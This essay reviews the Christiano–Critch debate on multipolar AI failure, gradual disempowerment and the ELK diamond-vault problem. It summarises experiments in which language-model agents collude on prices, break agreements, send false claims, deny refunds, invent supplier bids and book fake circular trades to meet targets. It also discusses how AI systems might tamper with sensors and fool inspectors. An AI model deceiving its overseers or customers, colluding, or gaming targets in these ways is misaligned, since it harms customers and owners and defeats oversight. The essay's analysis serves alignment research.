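A bigger bounty doesn't fix this. In the invented scoring from the previous section, a forged record earns 10 and an honest plan earns 6. Suppose an inspector would get those scores for staying silent, and that a warning earns 100 if people accept it and −10 if they reject it. The inspector then scores higher on average by reporting a real plot if the chance of acceptance is above about 18%, and by inventing a plot in a year without one if the chance is above about 15%. If people accept real and invented warnings equally often, any acceptance rate high enough to encourage real warnings also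 encourages false ones. A bounty of 1,000 lowers both thresholds to 2% or less, but the threshold for inventing a plot is still the lower of the two.

### What the objection needs

Rival systems would therefore expose the deception only if people could check an inspector's evidence without trusting the inspector, and rewarded warnings that proved correct. The inspector would also have to be independent, with no stake in the forged records. This is hard to arrange if it is a copy of the model it inspects, or if its own score passes through the same network. The reward would also have to arrive before the plotters seized control, because afterwards they would control the record of who earned what.

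Experience with human whistleblowers supports the part about payment. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Its findings suggest that a programme for reporting breaches of AI rules will work better if it pays and protects whistleblowers. Such a programme could matter a lot early in the story, when employees still understand what their companies are doing, but later they would have little to report.

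Developers may also train AI systems not to report deception unprompted. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, list coaching whistleblowers as one of four alignment failures in frontier models, alongside assisting fraud. There is good reason to worry about a model that encourages accusations on its own initiative, since the model may be wrong. But training against this behaviour could also suppress some of the warnings that rival systems are expected to give.

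Even if people believe a warning, it is useless unless somebody can act on it, and in the story a country that stops alone gives up its military position. One reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt while people can still shut the factories down. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example through debate. In a debate, AI systems criticise each other's claims in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Christiano answered that the researchers do try, and that the story's AI systems were trained with methods like this or better ones, but he wasn't sure that any of them would change the main dynamic. Wei Dai asked him to add a few words on what went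 wrong, which seems fair, because Christiano mostly assumed that debate fails. The watchdog passage gives part of the explanation. If one auditor always sees danger, another never does, and the person they argue before can't judge between them, the debate has more or less failed. Debate has a better chance when the two sides can reduce their dispute to something the judge can check.

In the same exchange, Christiano discussed AI-written propaganda and argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one, so an equally capable defender can see what the attacker is doing. This seems to support the objection, since by the same reasoning a rival inspector should often be able to recognise a plot against the cameras. But that helps the inspector's owner only if the inspector is trying to inform them, and no system in this story is. Competition can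 supply inspectors that are capable enough, but it gives them little reason to be honest about things nobody can check.

### What AI-run firms do in experiments

Researchers have begun to put language models in charge of competing businesses. The experiments below show rivals cooperating at the expense of customers or owners, and sometimes abandoning that cooperation. None of them tests how inspectors respond to a deception shared by all the systems they inspect.

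Cooperation doesn't require communication. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was software. With a unit cost of 1, the study's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn roughly 50% more.

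Across 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents typically settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect. Instructions that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a competitor led to lower prices, while instructions that only repeated the importance of profit led to profits near the monopoly level.

Part of the reason seems to be that the agents avoided price wars. They tended to answer a price cut with a cut of their own that faded over several rounds, and their written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether those plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The researchers report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.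 The agents' behavior is tacit collusion, and it makes Christiano's idea of cooperation without explicit coordination more plausible. However, each agent could see its rival's price every round, so neither had to trust the other with a secret.

Instructions can also prevent collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit and avoid collusion charged 1.474 on average, with an average profit gain of zero. The same paper includes a "Warden", an AI agent that fines firms in a pricing game. The Warden is the closest thing to an inspector in these experiments, but it receives both firms' prices and profits directly, so it doesn't have to work out whether the records are true.

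Agents that can talk to each other make agreements and often break them. The testing company Andon Labs runs simulated vending-machine businesses, at first with one model working alone. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced it was closing the business. Later models do far better, and in a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several compete at one location.

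*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 Arena runs, each simulating a year. Thirteen models took part. Each agent started with $500 and tried to maximise profit, and its instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception and collusion. An AI classifier, backed by checks against the simulator's records, labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About 65% of those contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion, so roughly one email in 40 was an attempt to coordinate against customers. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to join a pricing arrangement at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

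Agents that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, since the agents' reasoning confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of 218 flagged cases, mostly collusion. But the researchers also found 69 emails that would have looked fine to an inspector who couldn't read the agents' reasoning, which showed knowing misrepresentation.

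The study didn't settle whether models from the same company are more lenient with each other, which would make them poor inspectors of each other. The main classifier found no clear difference in misaligned emails whether the models came from the same company or different ones, but a GPT classifier found more when they came from the same company.

In an Arena contest reported in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), who summarises a TechCrunch article, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed it cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed, summarising the same coverage, counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one pact with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending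 Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

This is the best experimental support for the objection, since these agents betrayed each other as soon as it was profitable. But Sol's reward came from customers, who could compare $2.14 with $2.15 themselves, whereas an inspector in Christiano's story has to persuade people of something they can't see.

The tendency to form cartels doesn't move steadily in one direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier Claude models. Claude Fable 5 was later the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

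Models also differ in how they treat customers. When Andon Labs compared two models that had each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Claude Opus 4.7 paid none. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 ignored refunds too and invented supplier bids. Opus 5 didn't falsely promise refunds, but TechFeed says Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6 do so. Cheating a customer out of a refund is ordinary fraud, and the customer usually finds out.

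Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs also had Claude run a small real shop in Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, six language models and over 500 human users. The company monitored the agents for deception, power-seeking and scamming customers. These projects can catch an AI shopkeeper cheating its customers, but they don't pit inspectors against one another. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) does simulate a market, in which assistants acting for customers deal with agents that sell services. It measures, among other things, how well the customers do and how easily agents are manipulated. But Li and colleagues point out that it studies separate transactions, without competitors that persist for a year, so a long-running deception has little chance to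 develop.

The closest match to Christiano's fake profits comes from a simulated coffee trade. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The researchers saw no misconduct in the main 90-day runs, where the agents simply maximised profit. In later 30-day runs, each roaster's agent had to bring in $20,000 of revenue or lose its job. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, soon proposed a circular trade in which it and its rival would each sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so both would book $30,000. Payment would be due in 90 days, long after the simulation ended.

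With a profit target, two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each agent booked almost $12,000 of profit, and it kept the kilogram it had bought on its books at $12,000. One roaster then turned away real orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up its $12,000 kilogram first.

| Model running the rival roaster | Runs with an inflated circular trade: revenue target | Profit target, stock kept at purchase price | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
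|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Models from different developers were therefore willing to help each other produce false results, even though their firms competed for the same customers. Here they did so by explicit agreement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, objecting that the revenue would have no economic substance. Because the trade needed two firms, one honest firm was enough to stop it, which suggests that using a variety of models could do more to prevent such deception than competition between them. But Sonnet had no regulator to tell, and any accountant could have seen the problem with the offer.

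Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud eliminated the inflated trades, and the agents pursued their targets by legitimate means such as selling below cost. Writing down overpriced stock to recent market prices at the end of the run also made these trades rare. The two Astra agents then manipulated the market price itself by no longer selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run and selling it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept.

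## Whether the fault lies in each machine or in competition between firms

One honest roaster was enough to stop the fake coffee trades, but Critch worries about processes that continue when somebody refuses, because another participant does the job instead. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant.

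When a group of friends walks to a restaurant, the process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the friends can change places, and whoever is in front picks the route while the rest follow. Critch points out that someone who wants to keep one friend out of the restaurant may do better to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that some routes to human extinction are similar, and that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all operate.

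A process this persistent probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, the feedback is competitive pressure to produce. A company that automates a task gets faster and wins business, its rivals copy it or shrink, and the same thing happens with the next task. Because this pressure favours faster production and people are slow, Critch can predict the general direction without knowing whether management, engineering or banking is automated first. He doesn't think all such processes are harmful, and he supports a proposal to regulate AI through market-like competition, which he hopes would protect society just as persistently.

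If the Production Web destroyed humanity, Critch thinks it would be true both that many agents each played a part and that competitive pressure gradually excluded people. He compares these two explanations to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The first leads to the remedy of giving each agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the second to reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch wants both remedies and calls both arguably necessary. Christiano doubts that the second is needed for the Production Web.

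### The executive and the board

Christiano attributes the disaster in his own story to the machines themselves rather than to competition. When Critch asked about this in the comments, Christiano replied that every machine in the story is misaligned, because each one searches for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. None of them is trying to help people and failing because of what the others do. He added that intent alignment would also prevent the Production Web, though not every catastrophe that AI could cause.

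In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano asked about particular decisions. He argued that a company whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders could automate, trade and grow about as fast as any other, but would have to let the shareholders use the proceeds to live well and safely, because that is what they want. If farmland or oxygen were running out, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board long before such shortages.

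Critch answered that the board might hear a warning and go ahead anyway. At first the directors hold regular "alignment check-ins" with their automated executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to work without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, and they accept this. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing the same, but they never reach a deal. Critch considers this executive highly aligned because it does what the board tells it, and he blames the failure on the boards' lack of a deal.

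Christiano considers the same executive misaligned. If it pleases the directors with each decision while moving further from what they really want, or behaves well only while they can check, it is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

The two men partly mean different things by the same word, but the content of the warning also matters. Critch's executive tells the board that its decisions will fit a little less well, which directors under pressure could easily accept. An aligned executive that could foresee the end of the story would have to tell them that they and their families will die, a much harder warning to dismiss. Critch's account is therefore convincing for the early steps, where each loss is small and vague, but less so for the ending, unless the executive can't foresee it or the directors think they can't prevent it alone.

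Another reader questioned what it means for a company to be aligned with its shareholders. Companies mostly try to raise the value of their shares, but a shareholder may also breathe the air that the company pollutes for profit. If boards train their systems to maximise share value, the systems may do exactly that, which helps Critch show how a respectable company could harm its owners. But this would be an outer alignment failure, and Christiano would want to fix the objective the systems are trained on.

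### A million nearly aligned systems

Critch also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no matter. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). He meant this as a warning against rounding up, but he didn't say what the million factors stand for, and the answer depends a great deal on that.

| What 0.9999 stands for | Result |
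|---|---|
| The share of people's aims that survives each of a million successive handovers, with no correction | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ survives |
| The same, but people restore what was lost after every 1,000 handovers | At least about 90% survives throughout |
| The chance that each of a million independent systems is sound | About 100 systems are faulty |
| The chance that one model is sound, when all million systems are copies of it | 99.99% chance that all are sound |

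Multiplication is right when each link in a long chain loses a little and nobody repairs the loss, or when a million independent steps must all succeed. But if a million systems work side by side, 100 faulty ones are a disaster only if they can bring down the rest. The second row matters most for the dispute because people use check-ins to restore what has been lost. The calculation shows why dropping check-ins could be dangerous, but not that boards would drop them.

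A million handovers also seems far too many if each handover means one generation of AI designing the next. If each generation keeps 99.99% of people's aims, 99.7% remain after 30 generations, but if each keeps 90%, about 4% remain. The size of the loss at each step therefore matters more than whether alignment falls slightly short of perfect.

Small flaws can do great harm without any multiplication. One commenter imagined systems that give human values a weight of 0.9 and control of resources a weight of 0.1. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 firms run on such systems, and each can gain one unit of control by doing 0.1 units of harm to humanity. Each firm values its gain at 0.1 and the harm at 0.09, so it goes ahead. Together they do 100 units of harm, and each firm ends up far worse off, by its own standards, than if all had held back. This example supports Critch's case better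 than the millionth power does, but it also means that every firm would gain from an agreement to stop.

### Whether aligned systems would reach a deal

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the failures in Critch's stories were ordinary misalignment, since the management assistants and DAOs don't serve their own users. She saw two possible reasons why a world with many AI systems might need extra technical research. Systems aligned with different users might get stuck in a commons problem like the one above. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so making them safe couldn't make them less capable. But she thought people could perhaps leave the commons problem to their aligned AI systems, which would have an incentive to become cooperative if they assigned even a small probability to others doing the same.

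Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that governments would step in. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, their leaders would learn that they would die too. So few governments would have to agree that a bargain would be feasible. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could block them.

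Shulman gave no percentage when Critch asked how confident he was. He said the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to the bottom on control and safety this century, ending in involuntary human extinction, at 10% or more, and the chance of a unipolar takeover at no more than about 3%. He had lowered both estimates significantly over the previous three years, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers. Shulman thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk, including most of the risk from competition.

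Critch's post contains a shorter story, "Flash War", that fits his argument better than the Production Web does. Two countries each build a system to watch the other's weapons and set it to answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a second version, people decide to retaliate, but the system has misinformed them. The process here is deterrence of major threats with major threats, and it doesn't require either system to have goals that differ from its owner's.

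A commenter extended the story to AI systems that are mostly intent-aligned but bad at bargaining, and that persuade their leaders in good faith to make hair-trigger commitments. Shulman replied that any AI capable enough to run a nuclear arsenal without human direction should be able to forecast this. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might see a system excel in other fields and wrongly trust it in this one. Such an accident is possible because intent alignment doesn't guarantee competence, but it is hard to say how often an AI could be trustworthy enough to get the job and still be this bad at it.

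### Whether vigilance could last

One reader thought the argument was about whether constant vigilance could keep people safe from AI systems that faithfully pursue measures of profit or approval that aren't quite what people want. Vigilance here means monitoring, good institutions and limits on competition. On this reading, Critch thinks that vigilance could work and that reducing competition would make it practical. Christiano thinks correcting the systems' aims is nearly always easier than relying on vigilance, and his own story is an example of vigilance failing.

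Another comment suggested that Critch and Christiano imagine check-ins of different sizes. If one team can finish a check-in within a couple of days, an executive that needs it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still be too burdensome for a firm in a race. Both could be right at different times, because a few days of checking might be enough early in either story, but no number of meetings would help once nobody can understand the factories.

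### What restraint costs

How much a careful firm loses is therefore central to the disagreement. Neither man worked through a case, so here is an invented one. Three firms start at the same size. The first grows by 10% a month. The second spends some of its effort on caution and grows by 9% a month. The third pauses for one month to make its AI safe, then grows by 10% a month.

| Months since the start | Size of the 9% firm relative to the 10% firm | Size of the firm that paused once |
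|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90% | 91% |
| 36 | 72% | 91% |
| 76 | 50% | 91% |
| 120 | 33% | 91% |

After three years, the careful firm is 22 times its original size and the faster one is 31 times. Christiano would probably conclude that the careful firm is still a large part of the economy and has plenty of wealth to protect people with. He would also say that the true gap in growth rates is much smaller than one percentage point a month, because keeping people safe and comfortable costs little in such a rich economy. In his own example, someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99% loses about half their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is only about 31%, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

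Critch would focus on the board meeting after twelve months, when the firm is already 10% smaller than its rival. The directors can see where the trend leads and investors can move their money, but no single month's gap is big enough to alarm a government. He made almost this argument in the comments, where he said such advantages are too small to trigger regulation but not tiny once they add up.

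The last column shows what Christiano's argument depends on. If researchers can solve AI safety once, the careful firm pauses once and then keeps pace, but if every important decision needs a fresh check, the delays recur and the firm keeps losing ground. The example doesn't show which is true. It also leaves out markets in which a lead of a few percent wins everything, where even a firm that paused only once might not survive.

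Christiano also asked why people who only want power would outgrow people who want humanity to flourish but also invest for the future. Critch replied that anyone investing for influence will often find it easiest to copy or fund the most ruthless automated businesses. He said these businesses would then become common everywhere and could cooperate well because they share a simple aim. This draws on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might coordinate better than mixed ones. Christiano asked for a concrete case, arguing that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should weed out that kind of cooperation. Critch gave no example that met this request, and this remains the biggest gap in his side of the exchange.

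### Gradual disempowerment

The argument resumed in January 2025 over *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose case doesn't depend on widget makers cooperating. The paper argues that people could permanently lose influence over the world without any AI system plotting against them and without a sudden jump in AI ability. It begins with why societies serve people as well as they do. People influence societies deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Consumers do about 70% of the spending in the American economy, and labour receives about 60% of the income, so companies have to please people and pay them. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order.

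If machines do all this work, the first kind of influence weakens and the second disappears. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. In a mild outcome, people would grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank. In a severe one, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

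This extends Critch's argument to the institutions that Shulman was counting on. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution would move the burden from the economy to politics. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that adopt them may fall behind.

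Kulveit and colleagues also quote a newer estimate from Critch, who by 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, most likely beginning in the 2030s. His 2021 figure of 10% was a minimum, so his estimate may not have risen fivefold. His explanation had changed more clearly. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that he expects a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people to be okay with this outcome. If so, the fault lies partly in what some people want, and AI systems that faithfully served them wouldn't prevent this outcome. Critch responded by working in health technology, because industries that care for human bodies have a commercial interest in keeping people alive.

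### Who would lose power

In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson revives the case that Christiano and Shulman made. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. Wages may vanish, but people own the capital and will receive its income, and they can tax anything AI systems earn. If alignment works, the leaders of a few countries and companies can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose power. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

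He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment for years as the scenario unfolded. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would help improve the next, and if not, the danger would be closer to an ordinary AI takeover. But he accepts that systems might neither sabotage alignment research nor care about helping with it, which is close to what Christiano describes.

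Davidson tried to make the best case for the paper and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In this scenario, slightly misaligned AI gives its users an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using it and stop listening to warnings. The few who want the truth keep some control, but their share shrinks.

A defender of the paper illustrated the argument that competition is at fault with a contest between two teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to become as powerful as possible within a week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender expected the first team to win but its people to lose control. A critic asked why only one team could survive. If alignment were solved, the second team's AI could seek power just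 as hard and still let people decide how to use it later. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output.

The critic then supposed that alignment was not solved. The second team is at random between three months behind and three months ahead, and gives up one month to work on safety. It still comes first a third of the time. If the month's work has an even chance of success, the team's chance of winning with aligned AI falls from one in two to one in six. This reduction is severe, but it happens only once, and the critic would call the resulting disaster a failure of alignment.

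One of the paper's authors replied that this overstates the influence of individual people. Organisations develop and use most AI, and chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions as much as they direct them. An AI system aligned with a government might refuse to tell a citizen how to force it to reform. This seems fair about most citizens, but less so about leaders, who could choose what to ask their own systems.

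The answer also depends on what counts as disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way to get it back. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't settle how influence is shared among people. If a dozen owners controlled everything, humanity as a whole would still have influence, even though nearly everyone alive would have none.

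### The dispute in 2026

A few papers from 2026 test whether people could lose power without competition between firms. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system required to look after human welfare could leave people just as powerless, even without rivals, because its best strategy would be to remove their ability to override it. If that is right, reducing competition wouldn't be enough, and the fault would again lie in what the machine is trying to do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues formally that cooperation ends once AI neither needs people nor cares about them. In its model, people have enough bargaining power only while AI's dependence on them plus what it would lose in a conflict exceeds the share of resources they need. Economic growth doesn't change this, because it gives an indifferent AI no reason to share. Kulveit and colleagues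 describe how the need for people could disappear, but an AI that cared about them would still be a safeguard, as Christiano would expect.

Critch's view of the check-ins has more support. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), it becomes rational for each firm to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified. Automating junior jobs also removes the training that would have produced the next generation of human checkers, so firms find it harder to get work checked as their need for checking grows. But the paper names forces that could prevent this drift, including investment in AI that fails safely when oversight falters.

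*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is more hopeful about politics. It argues that people will still be able to vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only if they have earned trust. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to matter less once politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret the law, so these powers would be most useful early. There is little direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models, but the link it draws from those patterns to the fate of whole institutions is a prediction. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

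Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although societies have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. The criticism also applies to Critch's control loop, since he describes the pressure to automate in far more detail than anything that might counter it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and fear that AI-run police could prevent it. Jedlička isn't optimistic either, and thinks that major social conflict could break out before the most advanced AI arrives, because people expect it to arrive.

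By the summer of 2026, the companies building AI were in a position rather like that of Critch's boards. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might stop the labs from agreeing to a pause themselves, an obstacle Critch had mentioned in 2021.

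Critch predicted that each competitor would want the others to slow down, and many people at these labs evidently do. Shulman can reply that they warned the government openly while it could still act. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao warns that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Shulman's safeguard would then fail even though nobody had lied to the governments about the danger.

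## How the sensor problem became the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano told Critch that every machine in his story was misaligned, whatever the machines around it did. If so, researchers can learn a lot by studying one machine at a time. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) took this approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long report from December 2021. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and could make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, and they ask how to train the system to tell its owner what really happened. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but doesn't include in them, and researchers usually call the problem ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report, though Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

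### How much the problem owes to the story

In the comments on his story, Christiano counted the watchdogs among the misaligned machines because none of them honestly explains what is going on. He wrote that aligned systems would sit down with people, describe how the sensors were likely to become corrupted, and suggest policies to prevent it. These comments contain most of the later problem, in which a machine has information that would save its owner but nothing in its training leads it to share it.

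The ELK report never mentions the story, though, and its main text doesn't link to it. Some passages are still strikingly similar. The report imagines people who can't tell whether a factory in Tanzania is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone and rewrite the world's datacentres to record a perfect reward. The story also has seized datacentres and factories that nobody can understand. The report also describes a cake-making AI called Cakey, which launches a coup and forces people to rate its cakes 10 out of 10 for the rest of time. It is easy to see that Christiano worked on both texts, but these passages don't show that the story gave him the idea for the problem.

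The story and the ELK report are more firmly connected by their shared technical design. Christiano told Critch that the machines in the story implement the "unaligned benchmark", the design that safe AI has to compete with, and that people kept using them because nobody knew of a safe alternative that was similarly useful. The AI system in the ELK report has the same parts, and the report also uses the name "unaligned benchmark" for the system that any solution has to match. The report is therefore part of the search for a safe competitor to this design, and the story describes what might happen if nobody finds one.

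According to the report, Christiano reached the problem by a different route. He had been considering a "more ominous" failure, in which training produces a competent system that plans to bring about outcomes it cares about. This seems closer to the treacherous systems that his story mostly leaves out. It led him to look for ways to learn what such a system knows without building it. One proposal, imitative generalization, searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the resulting picture might be excellent and still be one that people can't interpret. If the original system cared about something simple in its own terms, such as its observations, people who had its entire model still couldn't tell whether its plans were dangerous. A system that cares about its observations closely resembles the machines in the story, so the two lines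 of thought overlap, but the authors don't say that either prompted the other.

The ELK report cites two of Christiano's other posts from 2021 that are direct forerunners. It describes *My research methodology* as setting out essentially the same way of working. *Teaching models to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* focused on a system that already contains a good model of people, because it has to predict what they do. The part that answers questions can then reuse that model to work out what a person would answer. The ELK report doesn't assume that the system already has such a model, since it could also learn to imitate people from scratch, and this makes the difficulty more general.

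An older problem called ontology identification underlies all of this. An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. People think about diamonds and robbers, while an AI system might represent the world as atoms, or in some messier way people have no words for. Ontology identification is the task of matching the two descriptions, so that goals people state in their own terms mean something in the AI's terms. ARC called this matching the core difficulty when it announced the report.

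The earliest account of the problem that ARC knew of was *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), and the ELK report says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deserve significant credit for taking an interest in the problem long before ARC did. ARC considered calling its own work "narrow ontology identification". Yudkowsky had already discussed essentially the same failure as the one at the centre of the report in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One reviewer who responded to ARC's announcement on LessWrong thought that most readers underestimated how old the problem was, but praised the new presentation.

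By 2021 there was also a large literature on sensor tampering. Forged camera footage was a familiar example, so its appearance in both texts is weak evidence that one inspired the other. The documents better support the view that both texts grew out of Christiano's earlier research than that the story directly influenced the report.

### A diamond in a vault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that houses a diamond and is full of sensors and mechanical devices for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate all the devices well enough to defeat a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

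The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. As in the unaligned benchmark, a second model learns to predict how people would rate each forecast, and a search procedure picks the series of actions with the best predicted rating. The simplest search would try every series, but a realistic one would use learned shortcuts.

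People can follow a plan that closes one door, but not one made up of thousands of small adjustments. They can still watch the predicted footage and see a diamond on its pedestal, but the footage could look the same whether the plan kept the thief out, replaced the diamond with a fake or interfered with the camera. One commenter on ARC's announcement pointed out that it is easier to control what an observer sees than to control everything else, so the search may select a bad state that looks good.

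The owner can still use the predictor itself. If a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, a predictor that correctly forecasts what the camera will show has presumably taken the picture into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. This requires less of the machine than Christiano had in the comments on his story, where an aligned system would also explain how the corruption happens.

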